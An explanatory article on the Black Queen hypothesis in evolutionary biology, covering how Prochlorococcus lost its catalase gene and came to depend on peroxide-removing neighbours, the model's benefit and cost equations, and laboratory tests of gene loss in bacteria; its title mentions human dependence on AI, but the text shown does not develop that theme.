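# The Black Queen hypothesis and human dependence on AI

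## What is the Black Queen hypothesis?

The Black Queen hypothesis is an idea in evolutionary biology about how organisms come to depend on their neighbours. Some of what a microbe does for itself, such as breaking down a poison, also benefits the cells around it. A cell that stops doing this saves resources, and loses little as long as enough of its neighbours continue. Over many generations, whole lineages can lose the genes for the function, and then they cannot live without their neighbours. Morris, Lenski and Zinser proposed this in *The Black Queen Hypothesis* (2012) to explain some puzzling bacteria of the open ocean. People who hand tasks to AI systems and stop practising the skills involved seem to be in a similar position, though whether they are depends a good deal on how the biology works.

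### The missing gene

*Prochlorococcus* is a genus of photosynthetic bacteria (cyanobacteria) that lives in the sunlit water of the warmer oceans. *Rival phytoplankton contribute to the cross protection of Prochlorococcus from oxidative stress* (Calfee, Bowden and Zinser, 2025) describes it as the most abundant photosynthetic organism on the planet. Yet no *Prochlorococcus* genome sequenced by 2012 contained *katG*, the gene for catalase-peroxidase, an iron-containing enzyme that destroys hydrogen peroxide. This is puzzling because hydrogen peroxide is a hazard in the water where *Prochlorococcus* thrives. Sunlight produces it from dissolved organic matter, and rain adds more.

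Morris, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Dependence of the Cyanobacterium Prochlorococcus on Hydrogen Peroxide Scavenging Microbes*, measured how serious the hazard is. They took surface water from 11 stations in the Atlantic and Pacific, filtered out the microbes, and left the water for 24 hours in roughly 80% of full surface sunlight. Peroxide rose from around 0.1 micromolar, a normal level for the open sea, to an average of 0.8, though this varied a lot between stations. The level did not change in water kept in the dark. In the laboratory, they exposed a pure culture of *Prochlorococcus* to 0.8 micromolar. After 48 hours, more than 99% of the cells were gone, apparently because they had burst.

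The microbes that the filter removed protect the sea's most common photosynthesiser from a day of sunshine that would otherwise be expected to make the surface lethal to it. Hydrogen peroxide passes through cell membranes about as easily as water does. A bacterium with working defences destroys the peroxide that gets inside it, which it has to do to protect itself. This keeps the concentration lower inside the cell than outside, so more peroxide diffuses in, and the cell destroys that too. When enough cells do this, the peroxide level in the surrounding water falls, and everything nearby benefits whether or not it contributed.

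The 2011 team checked that this was how *Alteromonas*, a common marine bacterium, helped *Prochlorococcus*. They grew *Alteromonas* in seawater medium for a day, filtered it out, and added a thin culture of *Prochlorococcus*, which grew well. When they added the peroxide back, the benefit disappeared. With *Alteromonas* present at the density of bacteria in the sea, vulnerable strains withstood at least ten times the peroxide that builds up in sterile sunlit water. Lu, Plummer and colleagues (2026) found, in *Vesicle-associated exudates from Alteromonas enhance growth and survival of Prochlorococcus*, that *Alteromonas* also helps in other ways later in the life of a culture.

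Oddly, the strains that live nearest the surface, where peroxide is highest, were the most sensitive to it. MIT9313, a strain from a deeper-living branch that split off early, could grow at 0.8 micromolar. It has no *katG* either, so its resistance must come from something else. *Prochlorococcus* seems to have lost its defences as it moved up into water with more peroxide. Morris and colleagues proposed in 2011 that the surface was already full of peroxide-destroying microbes when *Prochlorococcus* arrived, so it no longer needed its own resistance genes.

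*Prochlorococcus* probably once had *katG*. Most genomes of its closest relative, *Synechococcus*, contain the gene, and the simplest explanation is that their common ancestor had it and *Prochlorococcus* lost it. Bacteria also acquire genes from one another, and *katG* has often spread this way, sometimes even from bacteria to organisms with complex cells. Since *Prochlorococcus* acquires many other genes, Morris and colleagues infer from the continued absence of *katG* that regaining it would bring no net benefit. *Pelagibacter*, the most abundant non-photosynthetic bacterium in these waters, also lacks catalase. Together the two make up half or more of the microbes in some surface regions, so a minority of microbes must be removing hydrogen peroxide from the water for all of them.

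### Chance or selection?

A lineage can lose a gene through genetic drift or adaptive gene loss. In genetic drift, a deletion spreads by chance. In a small population, even a useless or harmful deletion can spread this way if the cells carrying it happen to leave more descendants. In adaptive gene loss, the deletion spreads because cells without the gene reproduce faster.

Martínez-Cano, Reyes-Prieto and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of small prokaryotic genomes*, give the standard rule for telling which will prevail. Multiply the effective population size, *N*ₑ, by the selection coefficient, *s*, which is the proportional advantage that the change confers. If *N*ₑ*s* is greater than one, selection decides the outcome; if it is less than one, drift does. (*N*ₑ is the size of an idealised population that would experience the same amount of drift, and it can be far smaller than a head count.)

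Both kinds of loss occur in the laboratory. When experimenters reduced *Salmonella* populations to a single cell every day, the bacteria lost large amounts of DNA, which often harmed them. When *Escherichia coli* populations were reduced to about five million cells each day, all 12 replicate lines independently lost the same block of genes, and the loss gave them an advantage of about 1%.

Losing *katG* gives a smaller advantage. The 2011 paper estimates that it reduces a cell's need for iron by 0.2%, phosphorus by 0.14% and nitrogen by 0.05%, on certain assumptions about how much of the enzyme the cell would otherwise make. If iron limits growth, and needing 0.2% less of it makes a cell grow 0.2% faster, an effective population of just 500 would be enough for selection to outweigh drift. Morris and colleagues assume a world population of about 10²⁵ *Prochlorococcus* cells. Because selection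 can act on such small advantages in large populations, biologists have generally attributed small genomes in very abundant free-living bacteria to selection.

The weak point in that reasoning is that a population's size today is a poor guide to its size when the genes were lost. Most of the shrinkage in *Prochlorococcus* happened long ago, in the ancestor of every branch except the early one that includes MIT9313, and two studies of that period reach opposite conclusions. Sun and Blanchard (2014), in *Strong Genome-Wide Selection Early in the Evolution of Prochlorococcus*, compared mutations that alter proteins with mutations that do not. They found remarkably few that do, a sign that selection was strongly removing them. Zhang, Hellweger and Luo (2024), in *Genome reduction occurred in early Prochlorococcus*, looked only at mutations that alter proteins and found an excess of the more drastic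 ones, which tend to do more harm. In their simulations, such an excess appears only when *N*ₑ falls to roughly 10,000 to 100,000 or below. They link the population collapse to a global glaciation that confined the cells to a few refuges, such as brine channels in sea ice, and conclude that drift was the main cause of the genome reduction.

Their argument seriously challenges the general claim about genome size, but it may matter less for *katG*. The bottleneck they describe came after the MIT9313 branch had split off. MIT9313 also lacks *katG*, so the gene was already gone by then unless two lineages lost it separately. Even with an *N*ₑ of 10,000, a 0.2% advantage gives a product of 20, well above the level at which selection outweighs drift. Neither paper makes this argument, which comes from combining the two, and it does not rule out earlier drift, a possibility the 2011 paper left open.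 In *Effect of cellular nutrient economy on the evolution of genome size*, Caceres, Krasovec and colleagues (2026) calculate that when phosphorus is short, selection in *Prochlorococcus* today can favour deleting even a single unneeded DNA letter.

### The name and the conditions

The hypothesis is named after the queen of spades in the card game Hearts, in which players try to finish with as few points as possible. The queen is worth as many points as all the other cards combined, so players try to avoid it, but someone has to end up with it. In the analogy, the card represents a function that takes a lot of resources to perform and that the community cannot do without.

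The name also alludes to the older Red Queen hypothesis, which says that antagonists such as parasites and hosts must keep evolving just to hold their own. That hypothesis is named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run just to stay where she is. The Black Queen hypothesis is about lineages that stop performing a task, which leads to dependence rather than an arms race.

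Morris and colleagues call the organisms that still perform the function helpers and those that have lost it beneficiaries. A function is leaky if some of its benefit unavoidably reaches other organisms. Helpers are passive on this account, and may just have been the slowest to lose the gene. The loss also limits itself, because the poison builds up as helpers become rarer, until a cell no longer gains by dropping its defences.

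From the cases they collected, the three biologists drew four conditions:

1. The product is expensive in energy or nutrients.
2. Only part of the community makes it.
3. It leaks enough for other species to use it.
4. The community needs it, and not only the organism that makes it.

If the product took few resources to make, a cell would gain little by stopping. If it did not leak, a cell that stopped making it would go without. If no cell needed it any more, losing the ability to make it would be ordinary disuse and would not leave any cell dependent on others. The requirement that only some members make the product is as much a result of the process as a precondition, since a community could begin with every member destroying peroxide and end with a few doing so.

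Nitrogen is an example of a leaked nutrient. Turning nitrogen gas into ammonium is among the most energy-intensive things a cell can do, and the species that can do it make up less than 1% of the cyanobacteria in the ocean. Some of the ammonium escapes, and other organisms use it. Losing the function does not always help a cell, though. *Reciprocal cross-feeding between bacteria can limit the emergence of metabolic dependencies* (2026) describes bacteria that grew more slowly on a partner's ammonium than on nitrogen gas.

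A cell that secretes a product cannot control which other cells use it. Iron barely dissolves in water that contains oxygen, so many bacteria release siderophores, molecules that bind iron and keep it available. Species that make no siderophores can also take up this iron. Some bacteria that nobody had managed to grow in the laboratory grew once a siderophore-producing neighbour was present.

Peroxide is the original example of a toxin that cells neutralize internally, and some bacteria do the same with antibiotics. Hesse and O'Brien (2024), in *Ecological dependencies and the illusion of cooperation in microbial communities*, cite strains of the pneumonia bacterium *Streptococcus pneumoniae* that inactivate the antibiotic chloramphenicol inside their cells, which lowers its concentration around them. In infected mice, sensitive bacteria that the drug would otherwise have suppressed survived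 when resistant ones were present. The experimenters introduced the sensitive strain themselves, so the result shows that the protection leaks to neighboring cells, but not whether a lineage would lose its own resistance because of it.

### Why this is not cooperation

Hesse and O'Brien think it is misleading to call all of this cooperation, as microbiologists often do. They use a definition from the evolutionary biologist Stuart West and his colleagues, under which a trait is cooperative only if it benefits the recipient and selection favoured it at least partly *because* of that benefit. Their example of a by-product that fails this test, also taken from West, is elephant dung. Dung beetles benefit greatly from it, but that benefit is not why elephants produce it.

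*Alteromonas* destroys peroxide to protect itself, which also protects *Prochlorococcus*. It would have reason to do this even if there were no *Prochlorococcus* in the ocean. The best evidence that such help need not have evolved to benefit the recipient comes from experiments by Calfee and colleagues. They found that *Synechococcus* and other rival phytoplankton also gave *Prochlorococcus* partial protection. These organisms use scarce nutrients to make their enzymes, and the enzymes help a more numerous competitor survive.

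If helping others left helpers with fewer offspring overall, biologists would have to explain why selection had not eliminated the helpers. The usual explanation is kinship, because such help can still spread if the recipients are close enough relatives to carry the same genes. Help that is a by-product needs no such explanation, because the helper performs the function for its own benefit and the beneficiary merely stops performing it. The two can therefore belong to different species, or even different domains of life.

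The two categories sometimes overlap. Siderophores are probably cooperative within a species, since they benefit relatives of the cell that releases them and selection favours the release partly for that reason, while a different species using the same iron is getting a by-product. A by-product can also turn into cooperation. If the helper loses some function that the beneficiary performs, each gains by keeping the other well supplied, and selection may favour cells that produce more than they need themselves. Hesse and O’Brien point out that this last step is hard to demonstrate in wild bacteria, because it requires comparison with similar strains that do not supply the partner.

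## When does it pay to lose a function, and when does the loss stop?

Morris and colleagues use three equations to compare what a cell saves by dropping a leaky function with the harm of not having enough of it. These equations let us calculate how quickly a loss would spread through a population and when losing the function stops being an advantage.

### Benefit and cost

The benefit of losing a function, *B*, is the proportion of a scarce resource that the cell saves:

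*B* = (*Q*ₐ − *Q*ₘ) / *Q*ₐ

Here *Q*ₐ is the amount of the resource that goes into one cell of the ancestor, which performs the function, and *Q*ₘ is the amount that goes into one cell of the mutant, which doesn't. For *katG* and iron, *B* is about 0.002. This saving helps the mutant grow faster only where iron limits growth.

The cost depends on how much of the function the mutant still gets from all sources, which the three biologists call *k*:

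*k* = *k*₀ + Σ (*N*ᵢ × *L*ᵢ × *k*ᵢ)

*k*₀ is the cell's own activity, which is zero if it has lost the function completely. The sum is the total that leaks from every strain in the community. For each strain, *N*ᵢ is the density of its cells, *k*ᵢ is the rate at which each cell performs the function, and *L*ᵢ is the strain's leakiness, the proportion of that activity that benefits others.

The last equation turns a shortage into lost growth. Suppose that a species grows at rate *μ*₀ with none of the function and at its maximum rate, *μ*ₘ, when it gets as much as it needs, *k*ₘ. (The small m stands for "mutant" in *Q*ₘ and for "maximum" here.) Suppose also that growth rises in a straight line between those two points. A cell that gets only *k* is short by the fraction (*k*ₘ − *k*)/*k*ₘ, and it loses that fraction of the extra growth, *μ*ₘ − *μ*₀, that the function makes possible. Dividing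 by the maximum growth rate gives the cost, *C*:

*C* = (*k*ₘ − *k*) × (*μ*ₘ − *μ*₀) / (*μ*ₘ × *k*ₘ)

If the mutant cannot grow at all without the function, *μ*₀ is zero and the cost is just the shortage, (*k*ₘ − *k*)/*k*ₘ. A mutant that gets 90% of what it needs then grows 10% more slowly. The loss spreads as long as *B* is greater than *C*.

### How fast a loss can spread

Morris and colleagues calculate the advantage of losing *katG*. They assume that other organisms keep peroxide low, so that *C* is zero, and that saving 0.2% of its iron lets a cell grow 0.2% faster. A population that doubles once a day has a growth rate of about 0.69 per day (the natural logarithm of 2), so the mutant's advantage is 0.2% of that, or about 0.0014 per day.

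This is enough to take over an ocean surprisingly quickly. If the mutant begins as one cell among 10²⁵, the ratio of mutants to ancestors has to grow by a factor of about 10²⁷ before mutants make up 99% of the population. The natural logarithm of 10²⁷ is about 62, and dividing that by 0.0014 gives roughly 45,000 days, or just under 125 years. For the first century or so, the mutants would be less than 1% of the population, and someone sampling the water would hardly notice them. They would then go from 1% to 99% in about 18 years. The size of the population makes little difference, since ten times as many cells would add less than five years.

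The calculation treats the ocean as one well-mixed population of constant size. It also assumes the mutant survives, although most mutants with such a small advantage die out by chance while still rare. The real spread would probably take longer, but even ten times longer would be very fast by evolutionary standards.

### Where the loss stops

As mutants replace the cells that perform the function, *k* falls and *C*, the harm from going without it, rises above zero. For a mutant that cannot live alone, the loss stops spreading when the shortage equals the saving *B*, so that supply has fallen to 1 − *B* of what the mutant needs. That is 99.8% of need if *B* is 0.002, and 80% if *B* is 0.2. (These percentages and the calculations in the next two paragraphs are not in the 2012 paper, but they follow from its equations.) The community can therefore end up with a larger shortage of a function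 that takes more resources.

The loss stops soonest when dependence is obligate, meaning that the mutant cannot live without the function. It goes further when dependence is facultative, meaning that the mutant can live without the function but grows more slowly. Suppose a mutant can grow at half its maximum rate without help. A given shortage then does it half as much harm as it would do to an obligate mutant, so with *B* at 0.2 the loss continues until supply has fallen to 60% of need. If the mutant could grow at 90% of its maximum rate alone, the harm would never exceed 0.1, so a saving of 0.2 would always outweigh it and nothing would stop the loss.

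*B* and *C* reflect only the current supply, not what might happen later. While there is a surplus, a cell loses nothing by dropping the function, so the community ends up with slightly less than enough and no reserve. Suppose that supply stands at 99.8% of need and a virus kills half the helpers. The mutants, which had saved 0.2% of their iron, now lose half their growth. If shortages like this took up more than about 0.4% of the time, the ancestor would grow faster on average and would keep its gene. Selection can therefore maintain spare capacity against frequent shortages, but it does very little against rare ones, because a deletion that can take over in 125 years can spread before a shortage that comes once in a thousand years.

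### Why some species keep helpers and others lose them

Suppose only the mutant and its ancestor are present, and water full of ancestors would supply each mutant with ten times what it needs. The mutants spread until the ancestors are down to about a tenth of the population. If the ancestors become rarer than that, the mutants get too little and grow more slowly than the ancestors, which recover. If the ancestors become more common, the mutants spread again. So the two can coexist in uniform water while competing for the same scarce resource, where ecologists would normally expect the faster grower to eliminate the other.

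The first mutants to lose a function can spread only if enough of its benefit leaks from their neighbours. *Limits to the evolution of metabolic dependency in spatially structured microbial communities* (2026) reports that *Escherichia coli* mutants that could not make an amino acid had an advantage only when their neighbours' leakage passed a threshold or the medium contained extra amino acid.

None of the sequenced *Prochlorococcus* genomes has *katG*, so *Prochlorococcus* did not end up as a mixture of mutant and ancestor. The equations also allow this outcome. If unrelated organisms supply enough of the function and do not compete with the mutant, *k* stays high as the ancestor declines. *C* therefore stays below *B*, and the mutant drives the ancestor to extinction. Morris and colleagues expect one species after another to lose the function this way, until no organism in the community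 could gain by losing it.

The condition about competition matters because the mutants can change how many helpers there are. If the helpers need the same scarce nutrient, the mutants' growth reduces *N*ᵢ and with it the supply. Some of the organisms that protect *Prochlorococcus* compete with it in this way. Calfee and colleagues ask whether these competitors contributed to its loss of catalase, but they think the question is impossible to answer. The mutants may also increase the number of helpers. Most bacteria that destroy peroxide in the open ocean live on carbon fixed by photosynthesisers, and *Prochlorococcus* fixes much of it. If losing *katG* allowed *Prochlorococcus* to fix more carbon, the loss would have helped feed its helpers. Morris and colleagues suggest that both *Prochlorococcus* and its helpers may have gained.

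### One loss leads to another

*B* is a proportion of what the cell needs, so it grows as the cell needs less. Suppose a cell requires 100 units of a scarce nutrient and performs several leaky functions that use 10 units each. Dropping one function saves 10 units out of 100, or 10%. Dropping a second saves 10 out of 90, or 11.1%, and a third saves 10 out of 80, or 12.5%. A helper that has lost nothing would still save only 10% by losing its first function. The streamlined lineage can also tolerate a worse shortage. Losing its third function would remain beneficial until supply fell to 87.5% of need, while the helper's first loss stops being beneficial at 90%.

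The effect is negligible when the saving is as small as that from *katG*, since an advantage of 0.2% becomes one of 0.2004%. It matters only for lineages that have already lost a lot. Morris and colleagues also assume that losing a function changes nothing else in the cell, but it often does. In *Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies*, Zomorrodi and Segrè (2017) used a computer model of the whole metabolism of *E. coli* to estimate how fast mutants would grow on amino acids that leaked from a neighbour. A mutant that made neither glycine nor threonine should have saved the most, but it grew more slowly than one that had lost only threonine, because the double loss also reduced its capacity to make other components it needed, such as serine. They found similar interactions in 34 of the other 188 pairs of amino acids they tested.

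Where savings do accelerate, the resource-intensive functions may pile up in the lineages that were slow to lose them. Morris and colleagues compare this to "shooting the moon", a risky strategy in Hearts in which a player tries to win by taking every scoring card, including the queen of spades. The microbial equivalent is a lineage that performs many functions others rely on. It needs a lot of resources and is probably rare, but the others cannot do without it. Ecologists call a species like this, whose importance is out of proportion to its numbers, a keystone species.

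Fullmer, Soucy and Gogarten (2015), in *The pan-genome as a shared genomic resource*, point out another advantage of keeping all the leaky functions. When a few cells survive a disaster or reach a new place, a single beneficiary would probably die, but a lineage with all the functions can start again by itself. Such a lineage could therefore provide some of the reserve that is otherwise missing. But they also describe a "strong" version of the hypothesis, in which no lineage in the community keeps every function. Each member has lost some and kept others, so all are both helpers and beneficiaries, and several have to arrive together to settle anywhere new.

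### When helpers keep nothing for themselves

The loss can stop only if a helper gets something from the function that a mutant does not. In the equations this is *k*₀, the helper's own activity. If all the benefit went into the surroundings, helper and mutant would receive the same amount. The mutant would then always grow faster, however little of the function was left, because it would save the resources that the helper uses to perform the function.

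Schuster, Foxall and colleagues (2017) proved in *Tragedy of the commons in the chemostat* that this ends in extinction. A chemostat is a culture vessel into which fresh medium flows constantly while the old culture flows out, so cells that grow too slowly wash away. In their model, cells need an enzyme to feed, and only some of them release it. These producers use part of their food to make the enzyme, while non-producers use all of theirs to grow. The ratio of producers to non-producers therefore keeps falling until there is too little enzyme to feed either type, and both disappear. Producers can persist on their own, but starting with any non-producers, however few, leads to extinction.

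In *How public can public goods be?*, Lerch, Smith and colleagues (2022) modelled a nutrient in well-mixed water and found that a producer must keep enough of the nutrient to gain more growth than it loses by making it. If making one unit uses up resources worth 0.4 units of growth, the producer must keep more than 40% of that unit. Usually either producers or non-producers eliminate the other type, and the two coexist less often than in earlier models. Successful producers multiply and take up so much of the nutrient that the non-producers starve.

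Lerch and colleagues distinguish nutrients, which cells use up, from services such as removing peroxide, which benefit every nearby cell without being used up. The coexistence that Morris and colleagues describe is therefore more plausible for peroxide than for nitrogen or iron. Catalase also gives its producer the required private benefit, since a cell that has it keeps less peroxide inside than outside. Cells can also keep making a completely public product if making it is tied to something that benefits them enough. Lerch and colleagues give the example of a cell that releases iron-binding siderophores into the water but keeps much of the nitrogen it fixes.

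In what game theorists call a snowdrift game, someone stuck behind a drift will clear it even if others use the path without helping, because being stuck is worse than shovelling. Helpers and beneficiaries can then coexist. *Cheating Promotes Coexistence in a Two-Species One-Substrate Culture Model* describes the Black Queen case as similar, except that the helper also gets some benefit that the others cannot. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by not contributing, whatever the others do, so the function disappears.

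Zomorrodi and Segrè showed that a single species can be in either game. Yeast growing on sucrose makes an enzyme at the cell surface that splits the sucrose into simpler sugars, some of which leak to other cells. In their simulations, yeast that used few resources to make the enzyme and captured a large share of the sugar eliminated the non-producers. The two coexisted at intermediate values, but when the enzyme took too many resources to make or too much sugar escaped, the non-producers took over and the population collapsed. Experimenters had already observed all three outcomes in real yeast. When the simulated medium contained extra glucose, the producers declined and died out because non-producers no longer needed them as much. Zomorrodi and Segrè also found that every amino acid in *E. coli* had a level of leakage above which the community would collapse, so they expect natural leakage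 to be lower than that.

The leakiness term, *L*ᵢ, can evolve too. Cells can do little to control peroxide, which crosses membranes by itself, but they may be able to reduce the leakage of a substance they actively pump in or out. Morris and colleagues accept that a helper would then need to benefit from leaking, or strains that leak less would outcompete it. *The advantage of leakage of essential metabolites* (2018) argues that work on the hypothesis had not fully addressed whether leaking can benefit the cell that leaks.

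### Curves and neighbourhoods

Morris and colleagues drew growth as a straight line for simplicity, and they expect their general conclusions to hold for more complicated relationships. But the shape of the line affects how safe the stopping point is. Suppose growth hardly suffers until supply falls to half of what a cell needs, and then drops steeply. The loss will continue until supply is near that point, where a small further fall would be catastrophic. Peroxide may work like this, since *Prochlorococcus* tolerates 0.1 micromolar but bursts at 0.8.

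Dividing labour sometimes helps only because of nonlinear effects. *Metabolic Complementation in Bacterial Communities* (Mori, Ponce-de-León and colleagues, 2016) modelled two kinds of cell that could each make a nutrient in two steps. Giving each kind one step reduced the total enzyme they needed, but only if the finished nutrient slowed the first step and the molecules passed easily through membranes.

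The equations also assume that every cell has equal access to what leaks out. But many microbes live in clumps and films, where the nearest cells get most of the benefit. The review *Spatial structure* explains that collapse is less final in these conditions, because cells from neighbouring patches can recolonise a patch where the helpers have died out.

The distance over which products are shared also affects which products each lineage makes. Fullmer, van Dijk and Takeuchi (2024), in *Interaction range of common goods shapes Black Queen dynamics*, simulated cells on a 200-by-200 grid. To reproduce, a cell needed six products, which it could make or get from cells within a certain distance. Every cell started out making all six, and random mutations then removed the ability to make individual products. When the products took few resources to make and reached only the nearest cells, one lineage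 kept making all six and another made none. When they still took few resources but reached much further, six lineages evolved that made one product each. Each of these specialists needs the other five nearby, and a small neighbourhood does not have room for them. When the products took many resources to make, the population sometimes collapsed.

One lineage shot the moon in these simulations because of how far the benefits reached, not because its neighbours saved more with each product they dropped. A cell gained the same fixed amount of reproduction for each product it dropped, so the proportional gain shrank each time.

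Cells that made nothing could also delay the division of labour. In one run, two lineages that made three products each lived with a non-producer for about four million time steps before three lineages suddenly divided the work. To find out why, the team replaced the non-producers with inert blocks that only took up space. The three-way division took over in none of the five trials where blocks filled a third of the grid, but in all six where they filled a tenth. Non-producers seem to delay specialisation mainly by separating cells that could otherwise supply one another.

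The order in which mutants appear can therefore determine the outcome. In simulations with 12 products, a non-producer that arose very early could leave one lineage making all 12 indefinitely, while a non-producer that arose late died out. Zomorrodi and Segrè found a similar effect for pairs of amino acids in a model without spatial structure. Two strains that each made one amino acid and got the other from their partner died out if they had to invade a population of full producers while a strain that made neither was present. Once the two were established, they tended to resist invasion by the strain that made neither.

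## What have genomes and experiments shown?

Most of the evidence for the Black Queen hypothesis comes from comparing genomes, as Hesse and O'Brien point out. The hypothesis can explain why *Prochlorococcus* lacks a gene that its relatives have, but nobody saw the gene disappear, and other processes can also remove genes. Biologists have therefore tried to reproduce such losses in the laboratory, mostly with *E. coli*. There they can follow a population for many generations and test how each loss affects growth.

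### A shared defence against peroxide

Morris, Papoulis and Lenski (2014), in *Coexistence of evolving bacteria stabilized by a shared Black Queen function*, recreated the *Prochlorococcus* case within a single species. They took a strain of *E. coli* that was sensitive to hydrogen peroxide and gave it the gene for KatG, the enzyme that *Prochlorococcus* lacks. The gene was on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA separate from the chromosome. Dividing cells occasionally failed to pass the plasmid to one of their daughters, so cells without the defence kept appearing.

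In medium without peroxide, the plasmid-free cells outcompeted the carriers, because making KatG took a lot of resources and brought no benefit. In medium with peroxide, the two types coexisted for at least 1,200 generations in three replicate populations, even though both lived on the same single resource. The plasmid-free cells kept relying on the carriers to remove the peroxide.

The balance between the two types shifted as useful mutations arose in one or the other. The carriers evolved to remove peroxide faster than their ancestor had, and the plasmid slowed their growth less. The equations treat the growth advantage of dropping a function as fixed, but here evolution reduced how much the carriers would gain by dropping it.

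A plasmid is much easier to lose than a gene in the chromosome, and KatG was a heavy burden for these cells. *Prochlorococcus*, by contrast, would have saved only about 0.2% of its iron by losing KatG. The experiment shows that helpers and beneficiaries can coexist when the saving is large, but it leaves open whether such a small saving could start the process.

Another experiment suggests that luck alone does not determine which lineage becomes the helper. Hesse and O'Brien describe how Adkins-Jablonsky and colleagues engineered one strain of *E. coli* to live on the sugar mannose and another to live on galactose, so they would not compete for food. Both carried a plasmid with the gene for an enzyme that breaks down the antibiotic ampicillin outside the cell. In 15 of 18 populations, the galactose strain lost its resistance and came to rely on the mannose strain, which stayed resistant throughout.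 If both strains had been equally likely to become dependent, a result this lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time.

The mannose strain had less natural resistance to ampicillin, so losing the plasmid would have harmed it more. In the equations, *C* was higher for the mannose strain, even if both strains would have saved the same *B*. The strains differed genetically only in the mutation that determined their diet, so a difference seemingly unrelated to antibiotics settled which strain would depend on the other.

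### Bacteria that stopped making amino acids

D'Souza and Kost (2016), in *Experimental Evolution of Metabolic Dependency in Bacteria*, looked for losses in the chromosome itself. They started with *E. coli* that could make all 20 amino acids and grew eight populations in medium that contained all 20 and eight in medium that contained none. Each day they moved 1,000 cells from each population into fresh medium. At intervals they tested 1,000 colonies per population for auxotrophs, microbes that cannot make a nutrient they need and must take it from their surroundings.

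In the medium with amino acids, the test detected no auxotrophs during the first 500 generations. By 2,000 generations, six of the eight populations had them. These strains had lost the ability to make ten amino acids on average, and some needed all 20. But they remained a minority, making up between 0.6% and 7.5% of the cells in those six populations. The highest share in any population at any stage was 20%. In one population, they reached 5.7% and then fell below the level the test could detect.

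Chance may have played some part because only 1,000 cells were moved each day, so D'Souza and Kost tested whether selection had favoured the auxotrophs. They competed 28 auxotrophs against the ancestor. The auxotrophs did better when amino acids were present and worse when they were absent. D'Souza and Kost then separately introduced into the ancestor 13 mutations they had found only in auxotrophs. Seven made the ancestor dependent, and four of those gave it a clear advantage when amino acids were available.

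This is good evidence that losing a function can be an advantage, though it is less clear why. Only one of the auxotrophs that D'Souza and Kost sequenced had lost genes for making an amino acid. Several others had damage in genes that regulate many processes at once. D'Souza and Kost think the advantage could come from saved resources, but it could also come from a rearranged metabolism or using amino acids as food.

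The experimenters supplied amino acids to those eight populations, so the populations grown without them are a better test of whether leakage from other cells is enough to sustain auxotrophs. Three of the eight populations grown without amino acids had auxotrophs at some point, at 1% or 2% of cells, and most of these strains needed only one or two amino acids. They could not grow alone, but they grew when mixed with self-sufficient cells from the same population. When D'Souza and Kost started a mixture with one type outnumbered a hundred to one, the rare type increased, whichever it was. Leakage can therefore sustain a few auxotrophs in a flask, but they did not become common in these populations.

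### When too little leaks out

*Limits to the evolution of metabolic dependency in spatially structured microbial communities* reports what happened to new mutants when cells stayed in place instead of mixing freely as the equations assume. The researchers grew *E. coli* in chambers 40 micrometres square and 0.8 micrometres deep, about the thickness of one cell, and photographed them every five minutes. About one cell in ten was a mutant that could not make methionine, proline or tryptophan. Medium with glucose but no amino acids flowed past the chambers, so the mutants could get the missing amino acid only from their neighbours.

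The mutants doubled every three hours, while the ordinary cells doubled every hour. When the team added the missing amino acid, the mutants doubled every 46 minutes and the ordinary cells every 50. Dropping the pathway therefore sped up growth by about 7% when the amino acid was supplied, but reduced it by about two-thirds when it wasn't.

The mutants also made the shortage worse for one another. When a mutant divides in a crowded chamber, its descendants stay beside it, and they all take up the amino acid without making any. The team looked at the cells within five micrometres of each mutant, roughly the distance over which neighbours exchange amino acids. When the share of mutants in that area rose by 10%, growth fell by 7% for the methionine mutants, 9% for the tryptophan mutants and 12% for the proline mutants. Individual cells varied a lot around this trend, but the trend disappeared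 when the team added amino acids, as we would expect if the shortage caused it.

In these chambers, a mutant's descendants could run short of the leaked amino acid after a few divisions, while mutants were still rare overall. In well-mixed water, this happens only once mutants have become common in the whole population. The mutants also slightly slowed the growth of the ordinary cells next to them, probably by taking up some of the leaked amino acid that those cells would normally take back.

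The team calculated from these growth rates that leakage would have to be about 25 times higher before the mutants could outgrow the ordinary cells. The three amino acids differ in how much energy they take to make, yet the mutants performed almost identically. When an amino acid is plentiful, ordinary *E. coli* cells mostly shut down the pathway that makes it, so a mutant saves only the resources that the remaining activity would have used. The energy needed to make a product can therefore be a poor guide to how much a cell gains by losing the ability to make it.

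The chambers differed from most natural habitats in some important ways. Cells in the middle were constantly washed out, so clusters survived only along the side walls, and the effect of clustering may be stronger elsewhere. However, the cells were also growing steadily, and the experiment did not include starving or bursting cells, both of which can release amino acids. By one estimate, viruses kill 20–40% of marine bacteria every day. Amino acids released by starving cells may be why auxotrophs could persist in D'Souza and Kost's flasks, where the cells used up their food between transfers and leaked amino acids stayed in the medium.

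Too little leakage was also the obstacle in a test with two species. Schakel, Fritts and colleagues (2025), in *Microbial cross-feeding stabilized by segregation of a dependent mutant*, studied the conversion of nitrogen gas into ammonium, a function that the 2012 paper had expected microbes to lose. They engineered a strain of *Rhodopseudomonas palustris* to release ammonium and grew it with two strains of *Vibrio natriegens*, one that could make its own ammonium and a mutant that could not.

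In shaken cultures, where all the cells had equal access to nutrients, the self-sufficient strain outcompeted the mutant within a day. The mutant did no better when it started rare. In the team's model, it would have needed a maximum growth rate eight times that of its ancestor to avoid extinction, but they estimated that the loss would raise this rate by only about 10%. A supplier that released 10 to 100 times as much ammonium would also have helped the mutant, but this one already released an unusually large amount. In earlier work by the same laboratory, *E. coli* that depended on an unmodified *R. palustris* at first grew at less than 1% of its maximum rate.

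The mutant survived when Schakel and colleagues separated it from its ancestor in still cultures. It could still get ammonium from the supplier but competed less directly with the faster strain. This is a route to dependence but not adaptive gene loss, because the mutation was harmful and the mutant survived by escaping some of the competition.

Separation helped the *Vibrio* mutant, while staying close together hurt the *E. coli* mutants, probably because of who supplied them. The *E. coli* mutants depended on the same cells they were competing with, so they could not get away from their competitors without leaving their supply. The *Vibrio* mutant depended on a different species, so it could move away from its ancestor and keep its supplier.

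### What protects *Prochlorococcus*?

Leakage is less of a problem with peroxide, because cells benefit from cleaner water without using it up. Calfee and colleagues measured how well different neighbours protect *Prochlorococcus*. They added peroxide all at once, to a level of 0.35 micromolar, to imitate a rain shower, and about twice as much in steps to imitate a sunny day. The table shows the approximate results.

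| Neighbour | Rain shower | Sunny day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% died | More than 99.9% died |
| *Synechococcus* | About 90% died | About 90% died |
| *Alteromonas* | No deaths from peroxide | No deaths from peroxide |

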